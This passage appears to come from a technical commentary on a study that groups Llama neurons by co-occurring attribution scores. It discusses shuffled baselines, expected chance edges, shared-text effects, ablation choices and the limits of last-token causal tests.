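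The 2.91% is a demanding baseline for activation groups, so falling short of it doesn't show that co-firing does no better than chance. The researchers made the shuffled groups from attribution groups that had each explained at least one prompt, and all of the neurons in them had already ranked among the most influential in their layer on some prompts. The shuffle swapped neurons between groups within each layer, so every group kept its size and layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. To find the chance level for activation groups, someone would need to shuffle those groups too. If the shuffled activation groups explained only 0.5% of prompts, co-firing would clearly carry some information.

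The activation scores changed which neurons entered the graph as well as which pairs got edges. Their poor result could mean that co-firing is a bad way to group neurons, or only that the five most active neurons are the wrong ones to start with. A fairer test would start with the same neurons in both cases and compare edges based on joint activation with edges based on joint attribution.

Five per layer is also a very small sample of the active neurons, about 0.03% of a layer. In a different model, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and lost little accuracy, so activation does help identify important neurons. The same share of a Llama layer would be about 1,100 neurons, and influential neurons could easily be among those without being in the top five.

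Finally, the causal tests favour attribution, because the attribution score estimates how setting a neuron to zero at the last token would change the prediction. This is reasonable when the question is what produces the prediction, but a group that stores information for later tokens could be real and still fail the tests.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give independent support for attribution, using SAE features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where a change occurred. Predictions based on how the features' activity varied with the output were correct in only 17% to 35%. Sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

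In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a 35% probability of following the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association to the task barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates that a feature's association with the task can differ from the effect of removing it, but doesn't show how common this is.

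They also prove, more generally, that analysing observed activity cannot distinguish between some functions that respond differently to interventions. Suppose F(*x*) gives the model's output for activations *x*. The function F(*x*) + ζ·(*x* − *x*₁), where *x*₁ is one of the observed activations and ζ is at right angles to every difference between them, gives the same output on every observed prompt. But it responds differently from F to an intervention that moves the activations along ζ.

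The proof matters most for small samples. Guo and colleagues tested it on sets of at most eleven similar prompts, which vary in at most ten directions, whereas ten million varied prompts leave far fewer directions unexplored. Guo and colleagues also studied single features rather than pairs, so their experiments support ranking units by attribution more directly than they support any particular way of drawing edges.

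### How many edges are luck?

With 430,080 neurons in the graph, there are 92.5 billion possible pairs, and some will pass the thresholds by chance. Suppose all neurons are equally likely to be in the top five of their layer, independently of each other. Each neuron then appears on

10,000,000 × 5 / 14,336 ≈ 3,488 prompts

and two neurons share 3,488² / 10,000,000, or about 1.2 prompts. Ten joint prompts give a z-score of 7.97, just short of the cut-off, so a pair needs 11. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the probability of 11 or more is about 7 in 100 million. That makes about 6,600 chance edges in the whole graph, or one for every 65 neurons. Since each edge has two ends, about one neuron in 33 would have one.

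This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten joint prompts had been enough for an edge, there would be about 60,000 chance edges. Real neurons also differ greatly in how often they appear. For two neurons that each appear on about 1,840 prompts, the expected number of joint prompts is 0.34, so five are enough for a z-score of 8. About one such pair in 35,000 would reach that score by chance. If every pair were like this, there would be 2.6 million chance edges, or about six per neuron.

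Even millions of chance edges would create few groups, because the lowest resolution γ is 32. Two neurons can form a group only if their z-score is above γ, and a larger group needs an average z-score above γ over all its pairs, including those without an edge. The most likely way for a pair to reach 32 by chance is to share five prompts when the expected count is 0.024. If all 92.5 billion pairs had that expected count, about six would reach 32, so sampling noise is not the main worry for these groups.

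Shared text has a much bigger influence. Suppose two neurons of average frequency matter only in one kind of text, which makes up 3% of the prompts, and appear independently of each other within it. They would share about 41 prompts and have a z-score of 36, enough for a group at the lowest resolution. If that kind of text made up 0.4% of the prompts, the z-score would be about 275, above the resolution of 256 that worked best. Raising the resolution therefore selects narrower kinds of text, such as prompts that end in the same word, but doesn't remove the influence of shared text.

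However, the usual objection that neurons may be linked only because they respond to the same text is weaker here, because both neurons must have a high attribution on the same prompts. Two neurons that respond to football reports get no edge unless both also seem to affect the next word. They could still affect it in unrelated ways, for example if one makes football vocabulary more likely and the other makes a plural more likely.

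Most of the groups that passed the tests do not look like topics. A language model classified 5,281 of them by function, and only 9% promoted the vocabulary of a subject, such as football or abstract algebra. These accounted for 3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained. Groups for common phrases accounted for 31%, and groups for grammar accounted for 15%, although they made up only 3% of the groups. Some of the labels may be wrong, and looking only at the next word makes local patterns easier to find than broad themes.

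As with Deng and colleagues' components, it is unclear how much the edges add to a simple list of neurons. To make such a list, researchers could average the attribution scores over prompts that end in "an" and take the six highest-scoring neurons in the same layers. Arora and colleagues find their circuits in a similar way, by ranking neurons on examples of a chosen behaviour. If the list passed the tests equally often, the graph's contribution would be showing that "an" is a useful category without anyone having to suggest it. That would still be valuable, but it could happen even if individual edges meant nothing.

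### What the tests could miss

All the interventions set neurons to zero. Li and Subramani point out that this value is arbitrary and not guaranteed to be neutral. A neuron could instead be set to its average activation, its activation on a contrasting prompt, or the constant that does the least damage. The choice matters most for the sufficiency test, which can zero tens of thousands of neurons at once. If many of them normally add a small constant to the residual stream, the model loses all of those constants, and a group that is sufficient could fail the test.

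The opposite error is also possible. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in smaller Llama models. With only one of these sets active, the 3-billion-parameter model kept about 70% of its accuracy, but removing that set reduced accuracy by only about 6%. The study concludes that success in a keep-only test can come from redundancy or from the removal of heads that interfere. Shilov and colleagues guard against redundancy by also requiring that a group be necessary. However, the interference in the "an" layers suggests that removing interference could still help some of their groups pass.

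*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers some reassurance about setting neurons to zero. It removed units that respond to grammar in two ways, by setting them to zero and by setting them to a mean activation. In Llama and four other models, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more, because the means were almost zero. In GPT-2, where the means were not almost zero, the correlation was only 0.54. However, the study describes the mean as an average over all units in all layers, which can be close to zero even if the averages of individual neurons are not. It would therefore still be worth repeating the sufficiency tests with each neuron's own average.

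The method also covers only the last token. To answer "2+5=", some neurons may process the two numbers where they appear, and others may add them at the equals sign. The graph cannot link the earlier neurons to the later ones, and the tests do not change the earlier ones, so the study cannot show whether neurons at one position drive neurons at another.

At each resolution, Leiden assigns every neuron to exactly one group, as the method of Yu and colleagues does. Pooling six resolutions lets a neuron belong to up to six groups and nearly doubles coverage compared with the best single resolution. Adding eight more resolutions raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%, so a finer search of the same graph is unlikely to add much.

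More varied text might give a different result. Shilov and colleagues report that the groups depend on the data used to build the graph, and a behaviour that is rare in educational web pages may never produce enough joint prompts for an edge. The 10.3% is specific to this method and this mixture of text, and does not measure the share of Llama's behaviour that small groups of neurons control.
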